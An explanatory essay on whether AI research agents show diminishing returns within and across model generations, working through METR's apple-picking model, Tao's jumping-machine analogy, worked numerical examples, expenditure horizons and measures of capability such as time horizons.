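# Do successive AI models gain less with each generation? The apple-picking model and the tortoise-and-hare pattern

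## Where the apple-picking comparison comes from and what it claims

The apple-picking model is a simple mathematical model of how much AI systems can add to research when they work without people. Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty of METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, introduced it in April 2026 in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*. They compare an AI system to a robot that picks apples beside a human. The robot is quick and cheap and clears the lower branches, but it cannot reach the top of the tree. AI companies already use their models to help develop the next ones, so forecasts of AI progress depend partly on how much of this work a model can do before people have to take over, and on whether each new model adds more or less than the one before.

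Cunningham and Shetty were trying to reconcile two observations from early 2026. AI systems were improving programs that experts had spent years refining, and solving mathematical problems that had been open for decades. Yet the people who followed this most closely kept saying that the systems solved only the easy problems.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who later led AI at Tesla, was one of them. In March he set an AI agent to work on the code that trains a small language model. An agent is an AI model that works on a task by itself over many steps, using tools such as a code runner. This one ran 700 experiments over two days and found 20 changes that made training faster (Kahn, 2026, *‘The Karpathy Loop’*). When Karpathy applied the same changes to a somewhat larger model, it also trained faster, by 11%.

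Besides the model, Karpathy used a harness, the software that gives a model its tools, memory and instructions. His was simple. It consisted of one file that the agent could edit, one number for it to improve, a time limit on each experiment, and a text file saying what to do, what to leave alone and when to stop. A person can also do a harness's job by hand. Liam Price, who had dropped out of college, did this while working on some of the thousands of problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. He would ask a chatbot for a proof, give the answer to a fresh copy to check, and repeat until the proof looked sound. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that by January 4, he and Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, had used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro to solve a problem about divisibility for which nobody could find an earlier proof.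 A better harness can improve results without a new model, so it is easy to credit the model with gains that came from the harness.

Results also depend on the budget. Expenditure is the total amount, in dollars, spent on an attempt, including experiments and either the model's computation or human wages. A marginal gain is the extra progress from one more unit of something, so the term is unclear unless the speaker names the unit. The unit may be one more dollar spent on the same model or one more model generation, which is a new model or family of models that replaces its maker's previous best. "Diminishing returns" can refer to either, and switching between the two meanings causes a good deal of confusion.

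Systems other than Karpathy's have also succeeded. AlphaEvolve, a Google coding agent that evolves programs by trial and selection, sped up a key step in training Google's Gemini models by 23%. In January 2026, TTT-Discover beat the best human version of one component of AlphaFold, the protein-structure program, by more than 15%. The engineers who set the task called the result "legit" and thought its strategy was much like that of the best humans, "but executed better".

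Even the enthusiasts had reservations. Karpathy called his agent's changes real but not ground-breaking. They included new values for constants in the training routine and, in one case, a different random seed, which is closer to luck than to discovery. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, put agents on an AI research problem that people had already optimized well. He judged that they made about as much progress as a strong professional would in a few days to a little over a week, mostly by tweaking. The Decoder reported a remark by the mathematician Terence Tao that the more AI contributed to a solution, the simpler the solution tended to be. Tao attributed this partly to selection, because autonomous systems suit long lists of obscure problems, many of which are easy.

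The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set quality in the shortest time, allows a rough comparison between human and AI contributions. In October 2024, a new training method called Muon, which came from original human research, cut the time by 21%. Developers of some very large models have since adopted it. Two later contributions from AI systems were less original. They used standard programming techniques, such as replacing a slow loop with a library call, and saved about 1.2% and 0.9%. The comparison may overstate Muon's advantage, because Muon arrived when training still took half an hour and large savings were perhaps easier to find.

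### Robot and human at one tree

In Cunningham and Shetty's drawing, the human and the robot have each picked four apples from their own trees. The robot took its four from the low branches and will soon run out of apples it can reach, while the human can pick at any height and still has plenty left.

Each apple stands for a possible improvement to an algorithm. Its height is how hard it is to find, and the robot's reach, λ, is the greatest height at which an agent can succeed, however much anyone spends. The equation counts apples below λ separately from those above it. Most earlier economic models of research instead add every discovery, trivial or profound, to a single stock of ideas.

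With two accounts, how much an agent gains depends on who has already worked on the problem. An agent that starts on an algorithm only people have touched will find low apples that they passed over, but a second such agent will find hardly any. So one agent may do as much as a person does in a week, but running it twice does not yield two weeks' work. The paper puts the agents of March 2026 at about a week of professional labour in one place and around a month in another, and describes its reading of the evidence as very loose.

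In the model, a sensible buyer spends on agents first, until another dollar would buy as much progress from a person, and then goes back to paying people. The buyer repeats this with each new generation of agents. Progress therefore comes in one-time jumps and returns to the ordinary human pace between them, whereas the standard models of AI-assisted research predict a lasting acceleration.

Cunningham and Shetty do not expect anyone to see clean jumps in practice, because companies release models in quick succession and keep changing the harnesses, human discoveries open up new work for agents, and people use AI as an assistant as well as leaving it to work alone. Researchers at METR reviewed the public record in August for *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026). They found that discovery had sped up sharply for software vulnerabilities and somewhat for mathematical results, but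 showed no clear acceleration for optimizations, the kind of discovery the apple-picking model describes. They added that AI companies may be keeping such gains private.

Cunningham and Shetty define an improvement as low-hanging if an agent can find it, however people would have judged it. This makes the statement that agents pick only low apples true by definition. The model could turn out false only if it includes the further assumption that the limit on agents' reach stays fixed as spending rises, or if someone measures height independently of what agents have achieved.

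### Tao's jumping machines

Tao had used a similar image in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in early 2026. He asked listeners to imagine a mountain range in the dark, with some walls three, six or fifteen feet high and some cliffs a mile high. Nobody knows which are which. Mathematicians light candles, draw maps and look for a partial track up a wall. AI tools are machines that can jump two metres, higher than any person can, though some of their jumps go the wrong way or end in a crash. They cleared the lowest walls, which stand for the Erdős problems that AI tools solved outright over about a month.

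Then the solutions stopped, "not for lack of trying". Tao knew of three attempts to run leading models on every problem in the collection. They turned up minor observations and some forgotten solutions, but no new solution by AI alone. He guessed that people would try again at the next big advance in the models and "a few more will be breached".

The sweeps suggest a ceiling because people paid for more attempts and got almost nothing new. Tao also said that an AI tool succeeds on any given problem perhaps 1% or 2% of the time. That figure is weaker evidence for a ceiling, because even with a low success rate and no ceiling, a buyer with enough money could pay for many attempts.

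In the orchard comparison, gains accumulate, so an agent that finds three small improvements has made an algorithm faster even if it never finds a fourth. In Tao's image, a jump at a wall either clears it or fails. Tao complained that the machines cannot get partway up, hold on there, pull others up and jump again, and that they forget what they learned when the session ends. Tests on mathematical problems may therefore produce only a list of solved problems and a longer list of unsolved ones, with no gradual slowing to observe.

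Patel saw both a pessimistic and an optimistic reading of the image. In the pessimistic one, AI tools can clear only walls lower than those humans can climb. In the optimistic one, once a model can clear a given height, its owner can run a million copies and clear every wall of that height, which no group of humans could do. Tao agreed, and said that AI excels at breadth and human experts at depth.

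He was right that later models would clear more walls, but "a few" now looks too cautious. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns distances between points in the plane. By September, Tao (2026) and 24 other Fields Medal winners had written in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* that AI models "can solve major outstanding problems in many fields of mathematics".

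### Three claims about diminishing returns

People who say that AI picks the low-hanging fruit may mean any of three things.

People who make the apple-picking comparison may mean any of three things. The first is that returns diminish within a generation. Each extra dollar spent on the same agents buys less than the one before, and the decline is steeper than for money spent on people. Agents therefore do better than people at small budgets but worse at large ones, which is the tortoise-and-hare pattern. The second is that reach rises between generations, so a new model succeeds at tasks the old one could not do at any budget. A model that could do only the same tasks as its predecessor, but at a tenth of the cost, would have the same reach. The third is that each new generation adds less than the one before it did.

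Cunningham and Shetty assert fading returns and rising reach, but not shrinking steps. They allow that agents working on AI research might improve the next generation by more than they were themselves improved, in which case progress would sustain itself without people. They write that this depends on "the shape of the tree", meaning how many simple improvements remain undiscovered and how many improvements require something deeper.

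A more ordinary search shows that some of the claims can be true without the others. Suppose a man looks for old coins on a beach with a metal detector that senses down to ten centimetres. His returns fade from twenty coins in the first hour to ten in the second and five in the third, and he will never find more than the forty that lie in the top layer. His neighbour sieves an identical stretch by hand, to any depth, and finds a steady two coins an hour. If both searches cost the same per hour, the neighbour draws level after twenty hours and leads from then on.

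The next year he buys a detector that senses down to twenty centimetres, which extends his reach to coins he would have missed in a thousand hours with the old one. Whether this second haul is smaller than the first depends on the beach. If the beach drew its biggest crowds eighty years ago, the deeper layer may hold sixty coins, and the new detector brings him a larger gain than the old one did, so the step grows even though returns faded.

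The answer can also depend on whether he counts the coins or their value. If the deeper layer had held only thirty coins, his second haul would have had fewer coins than the first. But if those older coins had been silver and sold for three times as much each, the second haul would still have been worth more than twice as much as the first.

In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, Nathan Lambert argues that adding more agents in parallel brings diminishing returns because similar models keep proposing similar solutions. He also expects AI progress as a whole to look more linear than exponential. Diminishing returns from similar agents don't settle what a different and better model would find, so this forecast has to rest on his other grounds, which include the difficulty of improving many measures at once and the limits on what companies can spend. Even if he is right, linear progress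 means that gains stay the same size rather than shrink.

Greenblatt is one of the four people whom Cunningham and Shetty cite for the view that AI is only picking low-hanging fruit, but he thinks the steps are getting easier in one area, software tasks that a computer can easily check. He argues that an agent that notices and repairs its own mistakes can keep going on these tasks, so beyond some point each doubling in the length of task it can finish comes more easily than the last. Part of his evidence is his own trials, in which agents did, by his estimate, three to twelve months of useful work on large software projects.

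## How returns run out within one generation

Of the claims behind the apple-picking comparison, the one that Cunningham and Shetty work out in most detail is that returns fade within a generation. Their model of a single generation is one equation for the share of apples still on the tree:

apples remaining = λ·exp(−r_H·x_H − r_A·x_A) + (1 − λ)·exp(−r_H·x_H)

Here x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on people and on agents, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which each finds apples for a given amount of money. The agents' reach, λ, runs from 0 at the bottom of the tree to 1 at the top. In the simplest case, where apples are spread evenly, λ is also the share of apples that agents can pick.

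The exponentials arise because the pickers search at random. They find many apples on a full tree and few on a nearly bare one, so each dollar removes a fixed fraction of the apples left. People and agents both look for the low apples, so spending on either shrinks the term that begins with λ. Only spending on people shrinks the other term, which represents the apples above the agents' reach.

### A tree with a hundred apples

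In this example, a tree has 100 apples, and an agent can reach 60 of them (λ = 0.6). A person finds apples at a rate of 1 and an agent at a rate of 10, and one unit of money is $100,000. None of these numbers comes from data.

A budget of 0.1, or $10,000, spent on the agent leaves 0.6 × exp(−1) + 0.4 of the apples, or 62 of 100. The same $10,000 spent on a person leaves exp(−0.1), or 90. But the agent soon has few apples left that it can find, and no budget will bring the number it leaves below 40. The number the person leaves keeps falling and reaches 40 at a budget of about 0.92, or $92,000. METR (2026) calls this budget the expenditure horizon, the point at which an agent and a person make equal progress and beyond which the person does better.

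Apples left on the tree:

| Budget | All spent on the agent | All spent on people | Best division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 62 | 90 | 62 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 61 | 35 |
| 0.92 | 40 | 40 | 23 |
| 2 | 40 | 14 | 8 |

Where the crossing falls depends almost entirely on reach. An agent twice as fast would still meet the person at about $92,000, because even the slower agent runs out of low apples long before then. An agent with a reach of 0.9 would stay ahead until $230,000. So halving a model's price saves customers money but barely moves the crossing.

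### When to go back to people

A sensible buyer switches from the agent to a person well before the crossing. An extra dollar spent on the agent brings in apples at a rate of r_A times the low apples left, while a dollar spent on a person brings them in at r_H times all the apples left. On a full tree these rates are 10 × 0.6 and 1 × 1, so the agent brings in six times as many apples per dollar. After $10,000 of agent work the rates are 2.2 and 0.62. They become equal when low apples make up a tenth of those remaining, because the agent searches ten times as fast but can reach only one apple in ten.

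To find the spending at which this happens, set the two marginal gains equal. The factor exp(−r_H·x_H) appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves

λ·r_A·exp(−r_A·x_A) = r_H·[λ·exp(−r_A·x_A) + 1 − λ]

Solving for x_A gives the switching threshold:

x_A = (1/r_A) × ln[λ(r_A − r_H) / ((1 − λ)·r_H)]

In the example this is 0.1 × ln(13.5), or 0.26. A buyer with $20,000 therefore spends all of it on the agent, and a buyer with $200,000 spends $26,000 on the agent and the other $174,000 on people. The formula applies only if λ·r_A is greater than r_H. Otherwise, people are the better buy from the first dollar.

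At the switch, 44 apples remain. A person working alone would have needed $81,000 to get that far, so the agent has saved its owner $55,000, which METR calls the cost saving. METR considers it a somewhat better guide to an agent's economic value than the expenditure horizon, but harder to estimate. The two figures are close when the agent's returns collapse quickly. For example, if the agent were a hundred times as fast as a person, the saving would be $86,000 and the crossing would still be at $92,000.

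### Two agents are not worth two people

The equation is easier to read with the human part taken outside:

apples remaining = exp(−r_H·x_H) × [λ·exp(−r_A·x_A) + 1 − λ]

Spending on people multiplies the total by a factor that can shrink as far as the budget allows, while spending on agents reduces only the bracketed term, which never falls below 1 − λ.

In the example, the agent picks 38 apples in its first $10,000 run, 14 in its second and 5 in its third. A person picks about 10 apples for the first $10,000, 9 for the second and 8 for the third. The agent's first run is worth $48,000 of human work, two runs together are worth $73,000, and no number of runs is worth more than $92,000.

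The bracket doesn't depend on how much people have already done. After $100,000 of human work on an untouched tree, 37 apples remain, and an agent that starts there can reduce that to 15. If the same agent had started on the untouched tree, it would have got stuck with 40 left, more than people left without it. An agent can therefore improve on the best human result even if it couldn't reach that result by itself. However, it picks only 14 apples with its first $10,000 when it starts after people, compared with 38 on the untouched tree.

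Earlier work by agents has a very different effect. If an agent of the same reach has already spent $10,000 on the tree, the crossing for the next one falls from $92,000 to $43,000. If the earlier agent ran up to the switching threshold, the crossing is at zero, because a person is then at least as good a buy from the first dollar. An evaluator who started the test at that point would find the agent worthless, although it had just saved its owner $55,000. METR therefore recommends testing agents on problems that other agents have not already worked on, and warns that a developer who trained a model on the same problem may also have used up the gains the test is meant to measure.

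When people take over again from the agent, each $10,000 of their work still removes 9.5% of the remaining apples. On a logarithmic chart, the two stretches of human work are parallel lines with a drop between them. But 9.5% of 44 apples is only about four, compared with nearly ten at the start, so human returns are unharmed in proportional terms but lower in number of apples. Proportional gains are the natural measure for quantities such as training time. On the NanoGPT speedrun, METR estimated that the cost of human work for each 1% improvement stayed roughly stable as training time fell from three minutes to a minute and a half, though it doubted that this would hold over a wider range.

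Cunningham and Shetty also fit their model into a standard one by the economist Charles Jones, in which progress depends on the total research done so far. An agent's work then counts as a one-time addition to that total. With the numbers above, the addition is worth at most $92,000 of human work, whether people have already spent $100,000 or $100 million.

### Little spending, much value

The buyer with $200,000 spent 13% of it on the agent. *Expenditure on Agents* (Cunningham, 2026) explains why this does not mean that the agent made about 13% of the progress.

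His argument uses elasticity, the percentage by which an output rises when an input rises by 1%. A company that gets value V from spending E on agents maximizes V − E by spending until one more dollar adds only one dollar of value. Elasticity is the value added by one more dollar multiplied by E/V, so at that point it equals E/V. Value per dollar spent, V/E, is therefore one divided by the elasticity.

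If the elasticity is 0.1 for agents and 0.5 for people, agents return $10 for each dollar and people return $2. A company that spends $1 million on agents and $10 million on people gets a third of its value from agents, for 9% of its spending. Cunningham expects agents to have the lower elasticity because, broadly, they either do a task more cheaply than people or cannot do it at all. There are few tasks that an agent can do but a person can do more cheaply. He presents this as a general impression of current agents, not a measurement.

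Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* gives a more extreme example, in which capital alone can bring people ten units of well-being and labour can add at most one more. Yet if capital keeps growing while labour stays fixed, labour's share of spending rises towards 100%, because extra capital becomes worth almost nothing.

Cunningham assumes that the value from agents and the value from people add up, but the numbers of apples they pick do not. With the $200,000 budget, the agent would pick 56 apples alone with its share of the money and people would pick 82 alone with theirs, but together they pick only 92 because both go for the same low apples. Dropping the agent and keeping the people's budget the same would lose the buyer only ten apples. The contributions do add up if the buyer counts the human work each represents. On that measure, the agent did $81,000 worth of work and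 people did $174,000 worth, so the agent did 32% of the work for 13% of the money.

An input's share of spending is a better guide to what a little more of it would add. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a company minimizes its costs, each input's share of research spending equals its elasticity. If agents' share is small, 1% more agent work would add little, even if agents have already added a great deal.

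They also cite a July 2026 report from OpenAI that the share of its research computing used to run models for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months, and suggest that the value of AI in research has risen dramatically. Greater reach on a single problem could hardly explain so large an increase, because raising λ from 0.6 to 0.9 in the example increases the best amount to spend on the agent only from $26,000 to $44,000. The growth could come from using agents on many more problems, or from engineers using models as assistants, which the apple-picking model leaves out.

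### Where the assumptions may fail

The exponentials follow from assuming that finding one apple makes the next neither easier nor harder to find. Cunningham and Shetty concede that people can direct their attention, and say it is unclear whether this would change the results much. It probably wouldn't change the crossing much, because an agent that never searched the same branch twice would pick its 60 apples sooner but still leave 40.

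Knowing that an agent has stripped the low branches could matter a good deal to the people who take over afterwards, because they can skip those branches. If they had been dividing their effort evenly over the tree, they could now search the top 40% two and a half times as thoroughly, and human progress would speed up after the agent finished instead of returning to its old rate.

In the same equation, people pick without regard to height, which seems less plausible because real researchers usually find the easy improvements first. Suppose people found low apples at a rate of 2 and high ones at a rate of 0.5. After $100,000 of human work, low apples would make up 25% of those remaining instead of 60%, and an agent would have much less to do. Contrary to the earlier conclusion, an agent's worth would then depend on earlier human work, and agents would do worst on the problems that people had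 worked on longest. How much this matters varies by field. Terence Tao told Patel that almost all of the roughly 50 Erdős problems solved with AI had practically no literature, so people had hardly started picking from those trees.

#### New apples and joint work

Human discoveries can also put new apples within an agent's reach. Cunningham and Shetty explicitly assume this doesn't happen, but it has happened in the speedrun. In November 2024, people cut training time by 8% by borrowing a pattern of connections from a 2015 computer-vision design, and later records kept building on it. One of the small gains that METR's agents found, worth about 0.1%, came from extending the end of training, which also delayed an adjustment to the Muon method that didn't exist until people had invented Muon.

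If this happens often, it undermines the prediction of one-time jumps. Suppose that for every ten high apples people pick, five new low ones appear, and agents pick these at almost no cost. Every dollar of human research then yields 50% more apples, so the pace of progress stays higher for as long as people keep working, even if the agents' reach never changes.

The model also has people and agents working separately. Cunningham and Shetty reply that AI both speeds people up and replaces them, and that they model only the replacement. They expect replacement to matter more in the long run but are not sure which matters more now. Some evidence suggests that joint work mattered more than replacement in early 2026. When Tao spoke to Patel, AI tools working alone had stopped solving Erdős problems, but people were still solving one or two through long exchanges among several mathematicians and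 several tools. One tool might propose a proof strategy and another criticize it. In his own trials with large software projects, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research expected that a person could help a lot by spending 15 minutes every day or so giving the agents tips, because the agents made mistakes that would be obvious to someone who barely knew the project.

METR expects people who use AI efficiently to do better than people or agents alone, but notes that some studies have found people doing worse with AI help than without it. AI assistance also complicates the comparison between people and agents. If it raises the human rate from 1 to 1.5, the crossing in the example falls from $92,000 to $61,000, which makes the agent look weaker even though only the human rate has changed.

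#### How far people and agents can reach

Cunningham and Shetty assume that people can reach every apple, while Tao's jumping machines leap higher than any human. A multi-generation version of Cunningham and Shetty's model, where λ can be 1 or more, allows superhuman agents but still measures height on a single scale. An agent that reaches higher than people can therefore pick everything they can, so the model can't represent agents and people with different strengths.

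Suppose agents and people can both find 60 of the apples, only agents can find another 30, and only people can find the last ten. The agent is ahead at every budget, so there is no crossing, but ten apples will stay on the tree unless someone hires a person. METR writes that once the crossing disappears across all of leading AI research, AI companies will have automated that research "by many definitions". In this example, the research would count as automated only under definitions that allow people to still have some useful work.

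The claim about fading returns depends most on the assumption that an agent's reach stays fixed however much anyone spends. Greenblatt's easily checked software tasks are an exception. More spending extends the agent's reach on these tasks because it can write tests and then spend a very long time improving its program against them. For tasks of this kind that need no new ideas, he tentatively estimated that the public models of March 2026, given about as much money as a person would cost, succeeded half the time at work that would take a person between a month and several years.

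Tao's figures suggest that AI tools had reached a limit on the Erdős problems. About 600 were still open when he spoke to Patel. If the tools had the same 1% chance of solving each one, the three sweeps he knew of would have solved about 18 in total, but they solved none. His success rate of 1% or 2% is more likely an average over a few problems that the tools could solve and many that they almost never could.

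Returns can diminish faster for agents than for people even if agents have no ceiling. Cunningham separates the claim that agents have a ceiling from the claim that their elasticity is lower than people's at every level of spending, and prefers the second because it can be tested without enormous budgets. An agent that gained the same amount with each doubling of its budget, as the newer agents in METR's runs roughly did, would have no ceiling, but a person making steady progress would still overtake it.

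A curve can also flatten because of the problem rather than the agent. Cunningham and Shetty acknowledge that they treat progress as depending only on thinking, when researchers also need scarce computing power for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues give two further causes. Code that already runs at 50% of the hardware's maximum efficiency can at most double in speed, whoever works on it. And if training has two necessary stages and agents can speed up only one, the other soon takes up nearly all the time. Having people work on the same problem helps distinguish these two causes, because a limit on the code's speed would stop people too, while a stage that only agents find difficult would not.

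#### A week or a month

This makes it hard to say how much an agent was worth in practice. Cunningham and Shetty give two figures for March 2026, a week of professional work and a month. For the week, they cite Greenblatt's estimate from a single AI research task. METR estimated that each 1% improvement in the speedrun took about 16 hours of human work. At that rate, a 40-hour week would yield a 2.5% improvement and four such weeks 10%. An agent could well be worth a week on one algorithm and a month on another, depending on how many low apples each still had. But Cunningham and Shetty offer both figures as general ones, and neither is precise enough to serve as a baseline for measuring later models.

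## What a smaller step between generations would mean

Even with a precise baseline for March 2026, anyone judging whether later models gained less would first have to decide what to count. The gain from a new generation could be measured by the reach it adds, by the number of tasks it solves that its predecessor could not, or by the value of those tasks. These measures are sure to agree only if tasks of every difficulty are equally common and equally valuable.

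Suppose a company has a backlog of 100 programming jobs. Fifty would take an engineer up to an hour, 30 between one and two hours, ten between two and four hours, and the last ten more than four. The company's first model can do every job of up to an hour, its second every job of up to two hours, and its third every job of up to four. The longest job a model can do therefore grows by one hour with the second model and by two with the third. The number of newly solved jobs falls from 30 to ten, so returns diminish by that measure. But if the company saves $200 on each one-to-two-hour job and $1,000 on each two-to-four-hour job, its savings from newly solved jobs rise from $6,000 with the second model to $10,000 with the third.

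In the apple-picking model, F(λ) is the share of apples below height λ, and the density f is how thickly they hang at a given height. A new AI model that raises reach from λ to λ′ brings another F(λ′) − F(λ) of the apples within range, which can be a large share or almost none, depending on f between those heights.

The developers of a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks, determine how many tasks it has at each level of difficulty. Thomas Kwa of METR wrote in January 2026 that benchmark developers mostly make tasks that models cannot do yet but may manage in one or two years. Tasks therefore cluster just above the reach of current models. The next generation solves many of them, and the one after that solves few more, even if both extend the reach by the same amount.

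A task's value can also be unrelated to its difficulty. Kwa mentions SWE-Lancer, an OpenAI benchmark of priced software jobs, on which a job's price did not predict whether a model would succeed. He had expected price to track the hours an engineer would need, and still did not know why it didn't predict success.

### Fixing height before the attempt

Cunningham and Shetty's circular definition of a low apple, as one that an agent can pick, would also make a comparison between generations useless. If a task's height is the number of the first generation to solve it, every generation adds exactly one unit of reach, so the steps can't shrink or grow. People make a looser version of this mistake when they decide a problem must have been easy because a model has just solved it.

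To avoid circular reasoning, someone has to record each task's height before any agent tries it. METR measures height by human working time. It pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks and averages the times of those who succeed, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It then fits a curve to each model's success rate against human time. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. For mathematical problems, the number of years a problem has stood open can also be a measure of height.

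Unlike the circular measure, human time can be checked against results, and it is only a rough guide to what agents find hard. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. If human time were the same as height, GPT-5 should have passed nearly every shorter task and failed nearly every longer one. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

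Human time is also a poor measure for comparing different kinds of work. METR found time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for computer tasks that depend on vision than for software tasks, partly because models perceive images poorly. A single number for reach therefore makes sense only within one kind of work, and even then it is the middle of a wide range.

### How one generation feeds the next

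Cunningham and Shetty extend their model over several generations by letting the robot eat the apples and grow taller. The apples are now improvements to AI research itself, so the more of them people and agents have found, the further the next agents can reach. The next generation's reach is

λ(next) = β·max(0, a − ā)

where a is the share of apples harvested so far, ā is the harvest needed before anyone can build a useful robot at all, and β is the reach that each further apple adds. Agents in each generation pick everything within their reach. People have picked a share h of the apples above it, so if apples are spread evenly, a = λ + h·(1 − λ).

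Suppose the tree again has 100 apples, the first generation has a reach of 0.6, and β = 1, ā = 0 and h = 0.5. The agents pick 60 apples and people have picked half of the other 40, for a total of 80, so the next generation has a reach of 0.8. That generation picks 80 apples and people have picked half of the other 20, for a total of 90, so the third generation has a reach of 0.9. The fourth has a reach of 0.95. The steps between generations are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05.

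They halve because people got there first. When reach rises from 0.6 to 0.8, it takes in 20 more apples, but people had already picked ten of those. Only the other ten add to the harvest and help build the next generation. In general, a step of size Δ takes in f·Δ apples, of which people have left a share 1 − h, and each of these adds β to the next reach. So the ratio of each step to the one before is

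β·f·(1 − h)

where f is the average density over the newly reached heights. In the example this is 1 × 1 × 0.5.

Progress sustains itself if this ratio is above 1. Cunningham and Shetty give the condition as β·f > 1, with the human share held fixed. That condition is exact only if people have picked no apples above the agents' reach (h = 0). If people have picked half of those apples, β·f must be greater than 2. When β = 1, this means the apples just out of the agents' reach must be more than twice as dense as average.

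Human work makes later steps smaller relative to earlier ones, but in this example the agents would not improve without it. With h = 0 and the other numbers unchanged, the first agents would pick their 60 apples, the next generation would have a reach of 0.6 again, and so would every generation after it.

The example keeps h fixed, but in Cunningham and Shetty's full version people keep picking. If they pick half of what remains above the agents' reach each generation, h rises from 0.5 to 0.75 and then 0.875. The agents' reach then goes from 0.6 to 0.8, 0.95 and 0.99. The steps still shrink, but less at first and more abruptly later.

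The steps may also stop shrinking once agents can reach higher than people. Suppose β is 1.2, h stays at 0.5, and apples continue at the same density above the height people can reach. Reach then rises from 0.6 to 0.96, 1.18, 1.41 and 1.69, in steps of 0.36, 0.22, 0.24 and 0.28. The steps shrink while agents work through branches people have partly picked, and grow once they reach branches nobody has touched. Shrinking steps below human level would therefore be a poor guide to the steps above it. Cunningham and Shetty describe the multi-generation model as just a proof of concept, and nobody has measured β or f.

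### Models in which agents have no ceiling

Most economic models of AI research do not represent reach. In some, AI takes over parts of the work and makes human researchers faster. In others, AI can already do whatever a researcher does, and further progress lets a company run more copies on the same computers. Both kinds usually describe the state of AI with a single number, often called software quality. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) explains that this number covers improvements both in doing old tasks with less computing power and in doing tasks that earlier systems could not do.

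In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord shows that several of these models reduce to one equation, in which AI capability A grows at a rate k·A^r. The extra research labour from better AI raises the exponent r, while the growing difficulty of finding new ideas lowers it. Capability grows exponentially if r is 1 and as the square of time if r is one half. In the second case, capability might be 1, 4, 9 and 16 in successive years. The yearly gains then rise from 3 to 5 to 7, but as percentages they fall from 300% to 125% to 78%.

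In such a model, a smaller step means that ideas have become harder to find, and a company can compensate by running more copies. In the apple-picking model, running more copies doesn't help, because a thousand copies of an agent have the same reach as one.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) comes closer to the apple-picking model because it separates the two kinds of improvement. Capability is the share of AI research tasks that AI can perform, and efficiency is how much research a unit of computing power yields on those tasks. The long-run acceleration depends on whichever has the lower returns. If that is efficiency, returns to capability could fall somewhat without reducing the acceleration.

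Progress per year can speed up even as the gain per generation shrinks, if the time between generations shrinks enough. If one generation gains 10 points after a year and the next gains 6 points after six months, the annual rate rises from 10 points to 12. Ord describes an extreme case in which successive gains shrink as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. Their total still grows without bound, and it does so within a finite period if the time each gain takes shrinks fast enough. He considers this very unlikely because some of the work, such as designing a better training method or a new way to make chips, takes months or decades.

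### The same steps in different units

In the worked example, each generation adds half as much reach as the one before, but the expenditure horizon, where the person draws level with the agent, grows by the same number of dollars each time. The horizon is about −ln(1 − λ)/r_H, because by then the agent has run out of apples it can reach and the person has to pick until the same number remain. Each generation halves the number of apples out of reach, and halving what remains always costs a person the same amount, ln 2 or 0.69 units, which is $69,000 with the earlier numbers.

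The steps grow when measured in a third unit, which is how far an agent gets through a series of jobs. Suppose the agent takes the jobs in random order and stops at the first one it can't do. If it can do a share λ of them, it stops on average at job number 1/(1 − λ), and this number doubles with each generation.

| Generation | Apples within reach | Expenditure horizon | Average number of jobs up to the first failure |
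|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | $92,000 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 80 | $161,000 | 5 |
| 3 | 90 | $230,000 | 10 |
| 4 | 95 | $300,000 | 20 |

All three columns describe the same four agents. Someone who owns a single tree would care about the number of apples. Someone deciding when to hire people would look at the dollars, and someone who wants to have an agent do a long series of jobs unsupervised would look at the last column.

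#### Long tasks made of short steps

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, apply similar reasoning to the steps within a task. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, whatever happened before, and cannot repair a mistake. It completes H steps with probability p^H. Setting this to one half gives the length of run that it completes half the time:

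H = ln(0.5)/ln(p)

At 99% accuracy per step, a model has a 50% chance of completing a run of 69 steps. At 99.9%, the run is 693 steps, so an improvement of less than one percentage point makes it ten times as long. For the run to double in length each generation, from one step to two, four, eight and 16, accuracy needs to rise only from 50% to 71%, 84%, 92% and 96%. Someone who tested only single steps would see gains of 21, 13, eight and four points and might think progress was running out.

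The same researchers found in an experiment that real models do not satisfy these assumptions. They gave models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with numbers, then supplied words one at a time and asked for a running total. The task needed no planning or outside knowledge. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first step, but by the fifteenth turn even Qwen3-32B, the best model in this part of the experiment, got fewer than half of its runs right.

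Accuracy fell as the runs went on, partly because models made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones. The researchers confirmed this by inserting errors into the conversation history. Making the models larger did not fix the problem, but letting them reason before answering did. When asked to handle many words in a single turn, GPT-5 with reasoning completed more than 2,100 steps, and the next best model, Claude 4 Sonnet, completed 432. The length of a run therefore depends on how a model behaves after an error as well as on how often it makes one.

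The experiment deliberately removed everything difficult about the task except its length. A problem can also be hard because one step needs an idea the model doesn't have, and being more reliable on the other steps wouldn't help. Time horizons mix the two kinds of difficulty, since a task can take a person eight hours because it has many easy steps or because it has one hard one. A model could greatly lengthen its horizon by making fewer slips and still be unable to pick any apple that requires a new idea.

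#### Whether capability has a natural unit

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of two engineers who use the same coding agents but could disagree about whether progress is slowing. One checks the agent's work every few hours and wants as much of it as possible to be right. The other wants to hand over the longest task that the agent can finish with a tolerable risk of error. If new generations cut the error rate from 8% to 4%, then 2%, then 1%, the share of work that is right rises for the first engineer by four percentage points, then two, then one. The second can roughly double the length of the task each time.

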